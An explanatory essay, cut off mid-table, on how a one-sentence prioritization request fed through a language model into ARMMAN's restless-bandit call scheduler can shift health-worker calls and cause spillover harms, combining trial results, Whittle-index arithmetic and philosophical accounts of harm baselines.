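# Spillover harms when one user's instruction changes a policy that serves many people

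## How one policy serves many people, and how a sentence can redirect it

Many organisations use software to divide something scarce, such as a health worker's time, among many people. The software follows a shared policy, which is a single decision rule that determines what many people receive. Researchers have begun to build systems that let a user redirect this policy with an ordinary sentence, such as "prioritize low-income mothers". This sentence is a prioritization request, a natural-language instruction to favour people with a stated characteristic. Following the request moves help towards those people, but because the total amount of help stays the same, some people not mentioned in the request can end up worse off. Their loss is a spillover harm, and the person who typed the request will often not know about it.

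The main case here comes from mMitra, a free service that the Indian non-profit ARMMAN runs for pregnant women and new mothers in the state of Maharashtra. It sends them recorded voice messages matched to the stage of the pregnancy and then to the child's age, up to the first birthday. According to ARMMAN's *mMitra* page, the service has reached 3.6 million women.

*Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's poverty line and about 22% of the mothers stop listening within three months. ARMMAN's health workers therefore phone some women themselves, to encourage them or to fix a practical problem such as a badly chosen time slot. In 2023 they could make 1,000 calls a week, while about 20,000 women enrolled every month. With roughly one call for every five new enrolments, most women will never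 get one. From April 2022, a system called SAHELI drew up the weekly list of whom to call.

### The model behind the call list

A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that gives an action for every situation the planner might observe. SAHELI's policy takes the current engagement of every eligible woman and returns a list of names. The list can have at most K names, where K is the budget, the number of calls the staff can make that week.

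The planner compares lists using a reward function, a formula that assigns a value to each outcome for each person. ARMMAN's was simple. In the original field trial, reported in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), each woman's reward was 1 for a week in which she engaged, meaning she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 for a week in which she didn't. Every woman's engaged week counted the same, whatever her income, age or schooling.

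A restless bandit model connects the rewards to the list. At each step, a planner helps at most K of N people, while everyone's condition keeps changing. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, so the literature calls each person an arm. "Restless" means that even the arms nobody pulls can change. A woman who gets no call this week may drift away or come back by herself.

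Each woman is in one of two states, engaging or not engaging. Her chance of engaging next week depends on her current state and whether she gets a call, which gives four transition probabilities. Nobody knows these for a woman who has just enrolled. Mate and colleagues estimated them by sorting past participants into 40 clusters with similar behaviour, then matching each new woman to a cluster using what she had told the health worker at registration, such as her age, education, income bracket and who owns the phone. Her place in the queue therefore depends partly on how past participants with similar registration details behaved.

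In the model, each woman's engagement depends on her own four numbers, and the women don't influence one another. They are connected only through the shared budget.

### The Whittle index, with a small calculation

Finding the best possible schedule is infeasible at this scale, even with all the probabilities known. The trial had 7,668 women, which gives 2^7,668 combinations of states to plan for. Planners usually use an approximation that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. It gives each woman a score, the Whittle index, for how much her expected reward rises if she is helped now. The planner scores everyone separately and calls the K women with the highest scores.

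Formally, the Whittle index is defined using an imaginary subsidy that the planner receives each time it leaves a woman uncalled. Calling her is still the better option if the subsidy is tiny, but not if it is huge. The index is the smallest subsidy at which calling her and leaving her uncalled are equally good.

In an invented example, two women are not engaging this week. Without a call, the first has a 10% chance of engaging next week and the second has a 40% chance. A call would raise each woman's chance by 30 percentage points. Once engaged, each has an 80% chance of staying engaged for another week, with or without a call. The planner values next week 90% as much as this week.

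Let D be how much more the planner expects, over all future weeks, from a woman who is engaging than from the same woman when she is not. For the first woman, D is this week's reward of 1 plus whatever advantage carries over into next week:

D = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1) × D, which gives D = 2.70.

(The subsidy cancels out because, at the point of indifference, the planner could leave her uncalled and collect it in either state.) The call adds 0.3 to her chance of being engaged next week, so her index is 0.9 × 0.3 × 2.70 = 0.73. The carry-over is smaller for the second woman, since she would probably have come back soon anyway. Her D is 1.56 and her index is 0.42.

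So the two calls have the same immediate effect, but the first woman still ranks well ahead. A planner that considered only the next week would rank the two women equally. The difference matters in practice because Mate and colleagues classed 48% of the women in their trial as "non-recoverable", meaning that without a call they had less than a 20% chance of returning in any given week.

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure the default policy when it is run on the plain reward of 1 or 0. More generally, the default policy is the shared policy as it ran, or would have run, without a request.

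### What the calls achieved

The first field test began on 26 April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 recently enrolled women into three groups of nearly equal size. ARMMAN started no calls to the first group, though women could still ask for one. In the second group, staff called about 225 women a week in order of enrolment (round robin). In the third, they called as many women each week but chose them by Whittle index.

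The researchers counted engagement drops. For each week, they subtracted the number of women engaging that week from the number engaging at the start, then added up the results. The group without calls accumulated 1,944 drops. The index group had 622 fewer (32.0%), with a p-value of 0.044, which is roughly the chance of seeing a gap that large if the calls did nothing. The round robin group had 101 fewer (5.2%), which could easily be noise (p = 0.740).

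Later papers quote this result as a cut of about 30%, which means that listening declined by about 30% less, not that it rose by 30%. About 1,575 calls produced 622 additional engaged weeks, or about 0.4 of a week per call during the trial. The comparison between the index and round robin isolates the value of choosing well, and the index's 28.3% advantage there had a p-value of 0.098, above the usual 0.05 threshold. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the trial, reducing noise by reshuffling women between groups on paper, and put the number of drops prevented at 815.

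The trial also showed how selective the default policy was. In the first week, every call chosen by the index went to a woman who was not engaging, and all of these women came from four of the 40 clusters, while round robin reached 20 clusters. Of the disengaged women called that week, 31.2% in the index group were engaging by the seventh week, compared with 13.7% in the round robin group.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes two more studies, run in 2022, the second with 15,000 women and 175 calls a week. Once the system was in routine use, Verma, Singh and colleagues compared 5,000 women with a similar group who received no calls and found 30.5% fewer engagement drops over twelve weeks. That came to about twelve extra seconds of listening per woman, although the quarter who had listened least beforehand gained 39 seconds.

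Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report more mixed results from a later trial of 9,000 women in three equal groups, two of which received 300 calls a week each. The older approach, which first predicts the transition probabilities as accurately as possible and then computes the indices, cut drops by only 10%. A newer approach, which trains the predictions directly for the quality of the resulting call list, cut them by 31%, close to the earlier 30% figure but with a different training method. Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023), in *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, an ethnographic study of the programme, also mention that early results from a follow-up experiment showed a smaller advantage over round robin than the first trial had.

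The evidence that more listening leads to better health is much weaker than the evidence that the calls increased listening. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts. Listening fell by 8.5% in the control group and rose by 3.6% among the women called. Of 23 survey questions on health and the programme, the paper highlights gains on three. For instance, 30.6% of the treated women surveyed were still taking calcium pills after delivery, against 24.4% of the control women. One of the three gains, on iron pills, had a p-value of 0.098, and about one question in 23 should pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The comparison may also be biased because the treated women in the survey had all picked up the health worker's call, while the control women had no such call to pick up.

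By the time the project ended in summer 2025, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues write, the system had served more than 350,000 mothers.

### Nobody typed a request

None of these results involved a prioritization request. A weekly scheduled job computed the indices from registration data and listening records and sent the list to an app on the health workers' phones. The callers had no way to enter a request such as "prioritize low-income mothers".

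ARMMAN did want the calls to favour women with lower incomes and less education, and Verma, Singh and colleagues checked afterwards whether they had. Women with little or no formal schooling made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those called. Households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up around 30% of the enrolled and almost 40% of the called. As the reward function treated everyone alike, this tilt must have come from the estimated probabilities, with the model predicting that calls to poorer women would do more good. Nobody had asked the system for this welcome result, and the reward function did not guarantee that it would last.

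Research on controlling the policy with language came later. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that turns a sentence into a reward function, and tests it only in simulation. There is therefore field evidence that the calls work, but only simulated evidence of what happens when a sentence redirects them.

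### Why people want to steer it with words

A fixed reward function doesn't change when a programme's priorities do. Behari and colleagues give the examples of a programme that moves into a new region, or one whose population shifts. A specialist then has to rewrite the reward function, which is slow because its numbers only indirectly determine who is on the call list. A health worker can't be expected to do it.

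Health workers also know things that the data leave out or get wrong. Ismail and colleagues spent six weeks in 2022 with the people who make the calls. A team leader estimated that husbands answered about 40% of them, so a woman labeled "disengaged" might just not have a phone. Many women move to their parents' home around the ninth month of pregnancy and can't be reached for weeks. Some have miscarried and still receive messages about the baby. A request about low-income mothers would depend on the income field, but hospital staff often guessed it from the husband's occupation or their general impression of the family.

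In the deployed system, such knowledge reached the model through its engineers. They learned from health workers that a second call soon after the first does less good. The pilot data showed the same pattern, with a first call bringing back about 30% of disengaged women and a repeat three weeks later about 20%. The engineers then lengthened the minimum gap between calls from three weeks to twelve. Typing a sentence would let a supervisor pass on such knowledge much more directly, but a reward function can only use characteristics that the database records. An instruction to "favour women who have gone to their parents' home" would have no effect unless somebody had entered that fact.

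A request also doesn't change the budget. Suppose the second of the two invented women is poor and the first is not. A supervisor asks the system to prioritize low-income mothers, and the new reward function counts an engaged week as 2 for them and 1 for everyone else. The index grows in proportion to the reward, so the second woman's rises from 0.42 to 0.84 and passes the first woman's 0.73. If one call is left that week, it now goes to the second woman, even though the first is less likely to come back without it.

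Verma, Boehmer and colleagues found in simulation that after the prompt "Prioritize agents with low income", low-income people did better than under the default policy and highly educated people did worse, although the prompt didn't mention education. If ARMMAN's staff received the same instruction, they would still have 1,000 calls to make that week, so some women would go without a call so that others could have one. The harm would depend on which women went without and how much they lost.

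## What counts as a spillover harm

Nobody promises the women enrolled with ARMMAN a call. So when a supervisor's request moves a call from one woman to another, whether the woman who goes without was harmed depends on her baseline, the situation her outcome is compared with.

### The definition

A request q causes a spillover harm to a person j if j's expected outcome under the policy that follows q is below j's baseline, and j is not an intended beneficiary of q. The size of the harm is the shortfall. With b for the baseline and E[U] for j's expected outcome under the new policy:

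harm to j = max(0, b − E[U])

Taking the maximum counts a gain as zero harm rather than negative harm, so one woman's gain can't cancel another's loss in the total.

The definition compares expected outcomes because actual ones can be impossible to compare. Suppose a woman doesn't get a call from a health worker and stops listening. If the call would only have raised her chance of continuing from 10% to 40%, there may be no true answer to whether she would have continued had she received it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if physical processes are chancy, the standard way of working out what would have happened leaves the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim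 would have been better off. But the definition requires only a worse expected outcome, and missing the call lowered the woman's chance of continuing to listen from 40% to 10%.

The definition also has to apply person by person. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example in which a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug 80% survive, but only the second kills patients who would have recovered without treatment, and they make up 10% of everyone who takes it. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in the average outcome always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Average engagement could likewise stay the same after a request while hundreds of women end up better off and hundreds worse off.

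### Four baselines

Take the two invented women again and call them Asha, who isn't poor, and Bina, who is. The last call of the week would raise Asha's chance of engaging from 10% to 40%. The default policy gives it to her, but the request moves it to Bina. Whether Asha has lost anything, looking only at next week, depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Asha's chance under it | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
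| Default policy | 40% | 30 points |
| No programme at all | 10% | None |
| Fair share (a coin toss for the call) | 25% | 15 points |
| Best feasible policy that honours the request | 10% | None |

The default-policy baseline matches what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends roughly this version: an event is harmful overall for someone if she would have been better off in the possible world without that event that is most like the actual world. This baseline is useful because it separates the effect of the request from everything else that is going on. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes a patient whose disease is getting worse and whose doctor slows the decline. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, yet the treatment helped. Similarly, women whom nobody calls tend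 to listen less as the weeks pass, so anyone comparing before and after would wrongly attribute to the request a decline that was coming anyway.

The account has a well-known problem, though. In an example Immerman takes from Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a man, and would have dismembered him if he hadn't been applying what he learned in anger management. The closest world without the choking is worse for the victim, so the choking doesn't count as a harm. Similarly, the supervisor who typed "prioritize low-income mothers" might otherwise have typed something that hurt Asha more, in which case the actual request wouldn't count as harming her. Defining the default policy as the programme's standing reward function with no request, rather than as whatever the supervisor would have typed instead, avoids this problem. Richens and colleagues similarly measure harm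 against a chosen default, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice.

Immerman's solution is to compare what someone did to a person with having done nothing to them. This is close to the no-programme baseline, and under it Asha suffers no harm, since ARMMAN did nothing to her. But then a programme that only hands out help could never harm anyone by leaving them out. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) make this objection about medicine in *Quantifying Harm*, where they point out that if the baseline is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A request to cancel every call would also count as harmless. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, also argue that Immerman's account fails when an agent performs several actions at once, as ARMMAN arguably does when it carries out a weekly call list.

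"No programme" is also ambiguous. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, points out that a victim's situation can differ depending on whether an agent stood idle or was never there, because somebody else might have stepped in if the agent had been absent. If ARMMAN had never existed, another charity might have phoned Asha. "No programme" is still the right baseline for asking whether she is better off with the programme, including the requests, than without it.

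A fair-share baseline requires a view about what the programme owes each woman. One view is that a coin toss should decide who gets the call. Another is that the call should go to whoever is least likely to come back without it, which would put Asha's baseline at 40%. Immerman rejects a related account, on which a person harms someone by leaving them worse off than the minimum that morality requires. The objection is that people can cause harm while doing their duty. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to protect a toddler still hurts the dog. Similarly, it may be right to take a call from a woman who had more than her share, but that is still a loss to her.

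*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) combines the two ideas. It counts an event as harming someone only if the event causes an outcome that is both worse than some alternative would have produced and below a "default utility", the level that person could reasonably expect. The harm is the default utility or the alternative's outcome, whichever is lower, minus the actual outcome. Applied to Asha's expected outcomes, with the coin toss as her default utility, the rule starts from 25% rather than 40% and gives a harm of 15 points. The rule also avoids counting a shortage as part of the harm. If custom calls for a $20 tip but the diner has only $5 and leaves $1, the waiter's loss is measured from $5, because the diner could not have given more.

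The best-feasible baseline counts only losses that the system could have avoided while still doing what the supervisor asked. With one call, there is no avoidable loss. Now suppose there are two calls and a third woman, Chitra, who is poor but already listening, so a call would make no difference to her. If the reward function counts an engaged week as 2 for poor women and 1 for everyone else, the calls go to Bina and Asha. If it uses 1 and 0 instead, Asha's Whittle index is zero, the same as Chitra's, and the second call may go to Chitra. Asha then falls 30 points short of what she could have had. A weight of zero is plausible, since in *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues give two sample reward functions for a request that favours two characteristics, and both assign nothing to people who have neither.

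However, people can disagree about which options are feasible. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues treat the number of people a programme can serve as a design choice, alongside the targeting rule. If ARMMAN could have hired another caller, the best feasible policy might have reached everyone in the example. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over a self-driving car that avoids a stationary car by swerving into a safety fence, injuring its driver. The manufacturer considers two options, hitting the fence or a worse crash. The driver argues that the car could also have alerted him, so he doesn't see the swerve as the lesser evil.

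A claim of spillover harm seems incomplete without a baseline. Northcott (2015) argues in *Harm and Causation* that one event can both harm and not harm the same person, depending on what it is compared with, but that once the comparison is fixed, the answer is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened. The default policy is the most useful baseline for measuring the effect of a user's request, since researchers can simulate the same women with and without the request.

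Norcross would say that the label "harm" adds nothing once someone has ranked all the options. That may be true for a planner who can see them all. But a supervisor who has just typed one sentence can't see them all, and she needs to know how much worse off her instruction would leave the women she didn't mention.

### Intended, unforeseen and wasteful losses

If the supervisor knows that the number of calls is fixed and wants some of them to go to poorer women instead of richer ones, the richer women's loss is an intended transfer, because the supervisor wanted it or at least accepted it to help the poorer women.

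In an unforeseen transfer, somebody else also gains from the loss, but the requester didn't know who would lose. Verma and colleagues' main example is the highly educated people who lost out after the prompt about low income, an effect they note the user might be unaware of. (Their simulation used ARMMAN's data for how women behave without calls, but synthetic numbers for what a call achieves.) Intended and unforeseen transfers differ only in what the requester knew and wanted. Two supervisors could type the same words and get the same call list, one intending the loss and the other not foreseeing it, so the list alone can't show which kind of transfer occurred.

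A loss is wasteful when it benefits nobody. When the spare call goes to Chitra, Asha's loss is wasteful, because Chitra gains nothing and Bina has her call either way. A fall in total engagement isn't enough to show waste. When there is only one call and it moves from Asha to Bina, Asha loses 0.73 of an engaged week over the long run and Bina gains 0.42, with later weeks counting slightly less. The total falls by 0.31 because Bina has priority, and no policy could have given her the call and left Asha as well off. Verma and colleagues warn that such falls can be severe when a request favours people who gain little from help.

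Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving the only call from Asha to Bina isn't a Pareto improvement, whatever the supervisor intended. When a loss is wasteful, a Pareto improvement is still available, because the system could help Asha without making anyone else worse off. These judgments depend on who is included in the comparison. Verma and colleagues plot Pareto fronts for requests that name two groups, and the plots measure only what happens to those two. A reward function could lie on such a front and still waste calls that would have helped people outside both groups.

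A Kaldor–Hicks improvement, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is a change in which the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. If everyone's engaged weeks count equally, moving the call fails this test, because Bina gains 0.42 and Asha loses 0.73. If Bina's weeks count double, her gain becomes 0.84 and the move seems to pass, but the doubling only reflects the supervisor's opinion about whose listening matters more. It gives Bina nothing extra with which to compensate Asha, and weeks of listening can't be transferred anyway. Even a Kaldor–Hicks improvement would leave Asha worse off unless somebody actually compensated her.

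An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a decision that the decision-maker doesn't take into account. Unforeseen transfers and wasteful losses fit this description. An intended transfer fits less well if the supervisor weighed the loss before giving the instruction. Asha is a bit like a shopper priced out by other buyers, except that those buyers also have to pay the higher price. The supervisor loses nothing by moving Bina up the queue, so she has no particular reason to find out how it affects Asha.

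### Is a spillover harm a wrong?

To show that Asha has suffered a harm is not yet to show that anyone has wronged her. Hanna stresses that the comparative account is about what makes an event harmful and doesn't settle how strong the reasons against it are. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* makes the modest claim that there is some moral reason against an action if it would harm people and an alternative would not. The argument that a spillover is a wrong has to go further:

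1. Someone is worse off than her baseline.
2. The request caused this.
3. She had a claim to the baseline.
4. Nothing outweighs her loss.
5. Therefore, following the request wronged her.

If harm is a matter of comparison, it is fairly easy to establish that someone lost. Seana Shiffrin thinks it isn't. Rabenberg explains in *Harm* that she takes a harm to be a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes seriously with their will. On this view, missing a phone call about health messages would rarely qualify, but going without an operation might, so the argument could still work for programmes that ration something more serious than calls.

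The usual objection to the causal premise is that leaving Asha out merely fails to benefit her. Hanna's reply uses a case in which Batman has bought golf clubs for Robin and the Joker talks him out of giving them. Hanna thinks that the Joker harms Robin, if only slightly, because Robin was going to get the clubs. He compares it with stealing medicine on its way to a patient. Justin Klocksiem, whom Hanna quotes, suggests looking at whether it took an intervention to prevent the benefit or would have taken one to bring it about. By that test the request did cause Asha's loss, since the software would have put her on the list if nobody had typed anything. (One could still blame the shortage of callers, and how to divide responsibility between the two is a separate problem.)

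The request could be the actual cause of Asha's missed call even if a budget cut would have cancelled the call that week anyway. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. They conclude that the heart attack still caused his death and harmed him. The definition above measures what difference the request made by comparing expected outcomes, which would put Asha's loss at zero, so it can miss causes of this kind.

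The premise about a claim is the hardest to defend. Beckers and colleagues also use golf clubs, but to show how expectations matter. If Batman keeps a set he had thought of giving to Robin, he doesn't harm Robin, who had no reason to expect it. Keeping the set does harm Robin if he has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set every season. Likewise, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects tips. Asha is more like the Robin who had no reason to expect the clubs. She doesn't know that her name was on a list, and it was there because past participants with similar registration details had behaved in a certain way. This kind of accidental benefit creates no entitlement. If a clinic had phoned every patient after a missed appointment for ten years, however, its patients would have reason to expect a call.

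The default policy may also be unjust. Suppose it favoured women who own their phones because they are easier to reach. It would still be the right baseline for measuring what a request changed, but it would give those women no grounds for complaint. If Asha does have a claim, it must rest on something other than the default policy, such as her need (she is the one unlikely to come back unaided) or a right to have someone consider her interests before the call goes elsewhere. Beckers and colleagues do not say how to choose the default utility, and accept that reasonable people will disagree about it.

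Priority is meant to redistribute, so when a transfer is intended, the supervisor can defend the judgement that Bina's gain matters more than the loss. If she didn't foresee the transfer, she can make that claim only afterwards, about losses she never weighed, and it may not be true. A wasteful loss benefits no one, so Asha wouldn't need a strong claim to the call to object to losing it.

Richens and colleagues make the weighing explicit by multiplying harm by 1 + λ, where λ is how much worse it is to cause a harm than to withhold an equal benefit. They developed this for a single person's benefits and harms, but the same arithmetic works for two people. When Bina's engaged weeks count double, her gain of 0.84 outweighs Asha's loss of 0.73 only if λ is below about 0.15. A supervisor who thinks taking a call away is at least a fifth worse than failing to give one should therefore leave the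 call with Asha.

### Some awkward cases

Suppose a group makes up 30% of the women and gets 60% of the calls, and one user's request cuts its share to 40%. Compared with the default policy, its members have lost a third of their calls. If a fair share is 30%, they still have more than that. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, recounts a similar case from Norcross, who imagines that his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but on his merits he deserved nothing. Norcross thinks it can be true to say either that the will harmed him or that it benefited him, depending on the conversation. If the baselines are stated, the verdict need not shift in this way. The group has suffered a spillover harm relative to the default policy, but it can't complain of unfairness. If its share had fallen to 20%, it could have complained of unfairness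 about the last ten points.

Few people could say that a fair share is exactly 30%, so *Quantifying Harm* replaces the single default with a range within which an outcome is neither a harm nor a benefit. Deciding who is over-served is a more serious difficulty. ARMMAN's mothers with little or no schooling received about twice their share of calls by headcount, but they may still have received too few if they need the calls more or benefit more from them.

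Groups also overlap. Verma and colleagues report total utility at each level of education, which doesn't show what happened to a highly educated woman with a low income. A request to help people with low incomes is meant to benefit her, even if highly educated women lose as a group. If she loses too, her loss is a failure of the request rather than a spillover.

Spillover harms are harder to identify when a request names two characteristics, as in "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". One of the sample reward functions from Verma and colleagues multiplies the two characteristics, so the planner is rewarded only for people with both. A poor young woman would then count for 0, where the default policy counted her as 1. If the supervisor meant women who are poor or older, the system has failed an intended beneficiary. If she meant only women who are both, the young woman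 has suffered a spillover harm. The software can't distinguish these cases unless the supervisor specifies which she meant.

Finally, the definition counts even very small losses as harms. If 10,000 women's chance of a call in a given week falls from 5% to 4%, and a call adds 30 percentage points to a woman's chance of engaging, each woman's chance of engaging falls by 0.3 of a percentage point. By the definition, each has been harmed, which sounds absurd. Hanna suggests that anyone bothered by trivial harms could ignore losses below a threshold. But together these women have lost 100 calls and about 30 engaged weeks, and a threshold applied to each woman separately would leave out that entire loss. It seems better to use a threshold, if at all, only when deciding whether to describe a particular woman as harmed, and to include every loss in the total.

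Beckers and colleagues note that people react inconsistently to small risks. Drivers ignore the danger of a fatal crash on the way to buy headache pills, but people object strongly if a poisonous gas exposes a city to the same one-in-a-million risk. People also mind more when a loss is concentrated. The 100 calls could come at random from 10,000 women, or all from women in one poor district, and the total harm would be the same. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the average harm in a group exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. Their method only works for groups listed in advance, so if a supervisor never thought of highly educated women, someone else would have to add them to the list.

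## From a sentence to a reward function

To act on the instruction "prioritize low-income mothers", a planner needs a numerical value for a week of each woman's engagement. In the Decision-Language Model of Behari and colleagues, a large language model sets these values by writing a line of code.

### How the system works

The supervisor supplies only the sentence. The software combines it with two other pieces of text. One is a numbered list of the 43 entries in each woman's record, such as whether she speaks Hindi (entry 12), whether her husband owns the phone (entry 24) and whether her income is between 0 and 5,000 rupees (entry 36). The other explains how to refer to these entries in Python, and asks for a one-line function that always pays more when a woman is engaging than when she isn't. The system then runs a loop:

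1. The language model writes candidate reward functions. In the experiments it wrote two per round.
2. The software trains a separate policy on each candidate by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in a simulated programme.
3. It simulates each trained policy, counts the weeks in which women engaged, and works out what percentage of those weeks came from each age group, income bracket, level of schooling and so on.
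4. The language model reads the original sentence, the candidates and the percentages, and picks the candidate that fits the sentence best.
5. The software adds the winner to the prompt for the next round, as an attempt to improve on.

The winner of the second round becomes the reward function. For a request to focus slightly on the oldest women, one result was s + 0.2s × oldest. The variable s is 1 if the woman is engaged that week and 0 if she isn't, and "oldest" is 1 for women in the top age group and 0 for everyone else. A week of engagement therefore counts as 1.2 for the oldest women and 1 for the rest.

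For the policies in step 2, Behari and colleagues trained a neural network instead of ranking women by Whittle index. They trained it with a penalty for every call, which, like the subsidy in the Whittle index, lets the software consider each woman separately.

The percentages in step 3 are shares of the total engagement each candidate produces, and no figures for the default policy are given for comparison. The language model therefore chooses a candidate without information on whether any group has lost engagement relative to the default, as highly educated people did in *Balancing Act*.

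Behari and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, could in principle carry out this search. The proof assumes the model has found the right entries in the record and always rates a candidate higher when its weights move closer to the true ones. The model can then adjust one weight at a time over a fixed grid of values until it reaches the best point on the grid. The number of attempts needed grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of grid values, but the experiments allowed only four candidates in total, so the proof is weak evidence about what the language model was doing in them.

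### The experiments on ARMMAN data

The language model was Gemini Pro, which Google has since replaced several times, so the scores may not reflect how current models perform. Behari and colleagues wrote 16 requests, all beginning "While still prioritizing all" and nearly all asking for a slight preference for some group. For each request, they also wrote a reference reward function by hand to represent what it meant. They drew samples of 48 women from ARMMAN's data on 7,668 mothers and repeated each test with 200 random seeds.

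They scored each policy by how much reward it earned under the reference function. A score of 0 means it did no better than calling women at random, and 1 means it did as well as a policy trained on the reference function itself. The default policy averaged 0.57. The language model's first drafts averaged 0.87, and the full loop 0.93. (The averages in the appendix are slightly lower, at 0.85 and 0.92.)

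The loop significantly improved on the first draft for eight of the 16 requests. The score fell for a few others, including a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest, where it dropped from 1.00 to 0.92. On the low-income request, the loop raised the score from 0.83 to 0.97, but when the researchers had the model reason step by step before writing its code, the full loop scored only 0.62. Across all the requests, step-by-step reasoning did not significantly improve the scores.

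These scores may overstate the system's performance. The published sample prompt contains a worked example, for a different request, in which everyone's engaged week earns 0.1 and a favoured woman's earns 2 more. All 16 reference functions use those two numbers. In one published transcript, one of the two candidates also uses them, and the model picks it. At least some of the agreement between the model's functions and the researchers' could therefore come from copying the example.

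The researchers also checked whether the model's functions used the same entries in the record as their own reference functions. For the low-income request, on average only 29% of the entries in the model's functions were also in the reference function. For a request to favour women who don't own their phone, the figure was 11%, although the policies scored 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds substitutes correlated with the right entries. Another possibility is that it wrote "not the woman's own phone" where the reference had "husband's phone or family's phone". The two phrases mean the same thing but share no entries, so this would count as a complete miss.

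All of this work was done in English and in simulation. Behari and colleagues write that any real use would need field tests, approval from ethics boards, and health experts to monitor the percentages and step in when a request is unclear. In *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), Verma and colleagues still list steering by language among recent research.

### Where the system fixes the meaning of a request

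A supervisor who types a request decides only whom to favour. Turning the request into code takes several more decisions, and she may not know that anyone has made them.

The model has to select which entries in the record count. Behari and colleagues asked the system to infer which women might have technical trouble reaching a phone, and to give them slight preference. Their own reference function favoured women whose husband or family owned the phone. In a published transcript, the model chose a function that gave the most weight to women aged 10 to 20, followed by women aged 21 to 30, Gujarati speakers, and then women whose family owned the phone. The simulation results did little to reveal this strange weighting. About 66% of engaged weeks came from women without their own phone, against 65% for the other candidate, so the chosen function looked marginally better.

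People's interpretations of a request can be surprising too. One request was to favour "impoverished younger mothers" by combining age and education, so the reference function checks whether a woman can read rather than how much she earns. It would give no priority to a very poor young woman who had finished school.

Another decision is which incomes count as low. For a request about the bottom 12.5% of incomes, the reference function covers the bracket from 0 to 5,000 rupees but leaves out the database's separate bracket for women with no income. For a request about "the absolute lowest earners", the reference function covers three brackets: no income, up to 5,000 rupees, and 5,001 to 10,000. The second request sounds narrower but covers many more women, since the 5,001 to 10,000 bracket alone held around 30% of those enrolled in the deployed programme.

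In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that such requests don't define "low" and "high". They scored their results by taking the words to mean the most extreme value of a characteristic, then repeated the analysis with the two or three most extreme values and found very similar trends. This suggests that their comparison between methods doesn't depend much on the definition, but a woman just above the cut-off still loses her priority.

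The strength of the preference is also open. In the reference functions, a favoured woman's engaged week is worth 2.1 and everyone else's is worth 0.1, so "slightly" means 21 times as much. The language model's functions ranged widely. To see what this does to a call list, suppose that Bina belongs to the favoured group and Asha doesn't. With equal weights their Whittle indices are 0.42 and 0.73, so Bina gets the last call once her engaged weeks count more than about 1.73 times as much as Asha's. The functions below all come from Behari and colleagues' tests, and all are readings of "slightly":

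| Reward function | Who wrote it | Weight, favoured to others | Last call goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + 0.2s × favoured | Model, after the loop | 1.2 to 1 | Asha |
| 0.6s + 0.4s × favoured | Model, first draft | 1.67 to 1 | Asha |
| 2s + 2s × favoured | Model, losing candidate | 2 to 1 | Bina |
| 0.1s + 2s × favoured | Researchers, as reference | 21 to 1 | Bina |
| 0.1s + 3.5s × favoured | Model, winning candidate | 36 to 1 | Bina |

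The model chose a reward function with a 36 to 1 weighting over one with 2 to 1 for a request to focus slightly on middle-aged Marathi speakers. Behari and colleagues count this as a success because 36 to 1 was closer to their own weights. The two hardly differed in the simulation, with Marathi speakers accounting for 83% of engaged weeks under one and 82% under the other. This is probably because a weight matters only when it changes who gets called. Once Bina is ahead of Asha, putting her further ahead doesn't change their order, though it may still move her past somebody else.

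### When a request names two characteristics

Suppose a supervisor asks the system to "prioritize low-income mothers and older mothers". Let A be 0 for a woman with a low income and 1 otherwise, and let B be 1 for an older woman and 0 otherwise. The request is then to prioritize A = 0 and B = 1. The two sample reward functions that Verma and colleagues give for such a request are a product, s(1−A)B, and a sum, s(1−A) + sB. A third possibility, also common in the code that language models write, joins the conditions with "or". An engaged week is then worth:

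| Person | Default | Product | Sum | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and older (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
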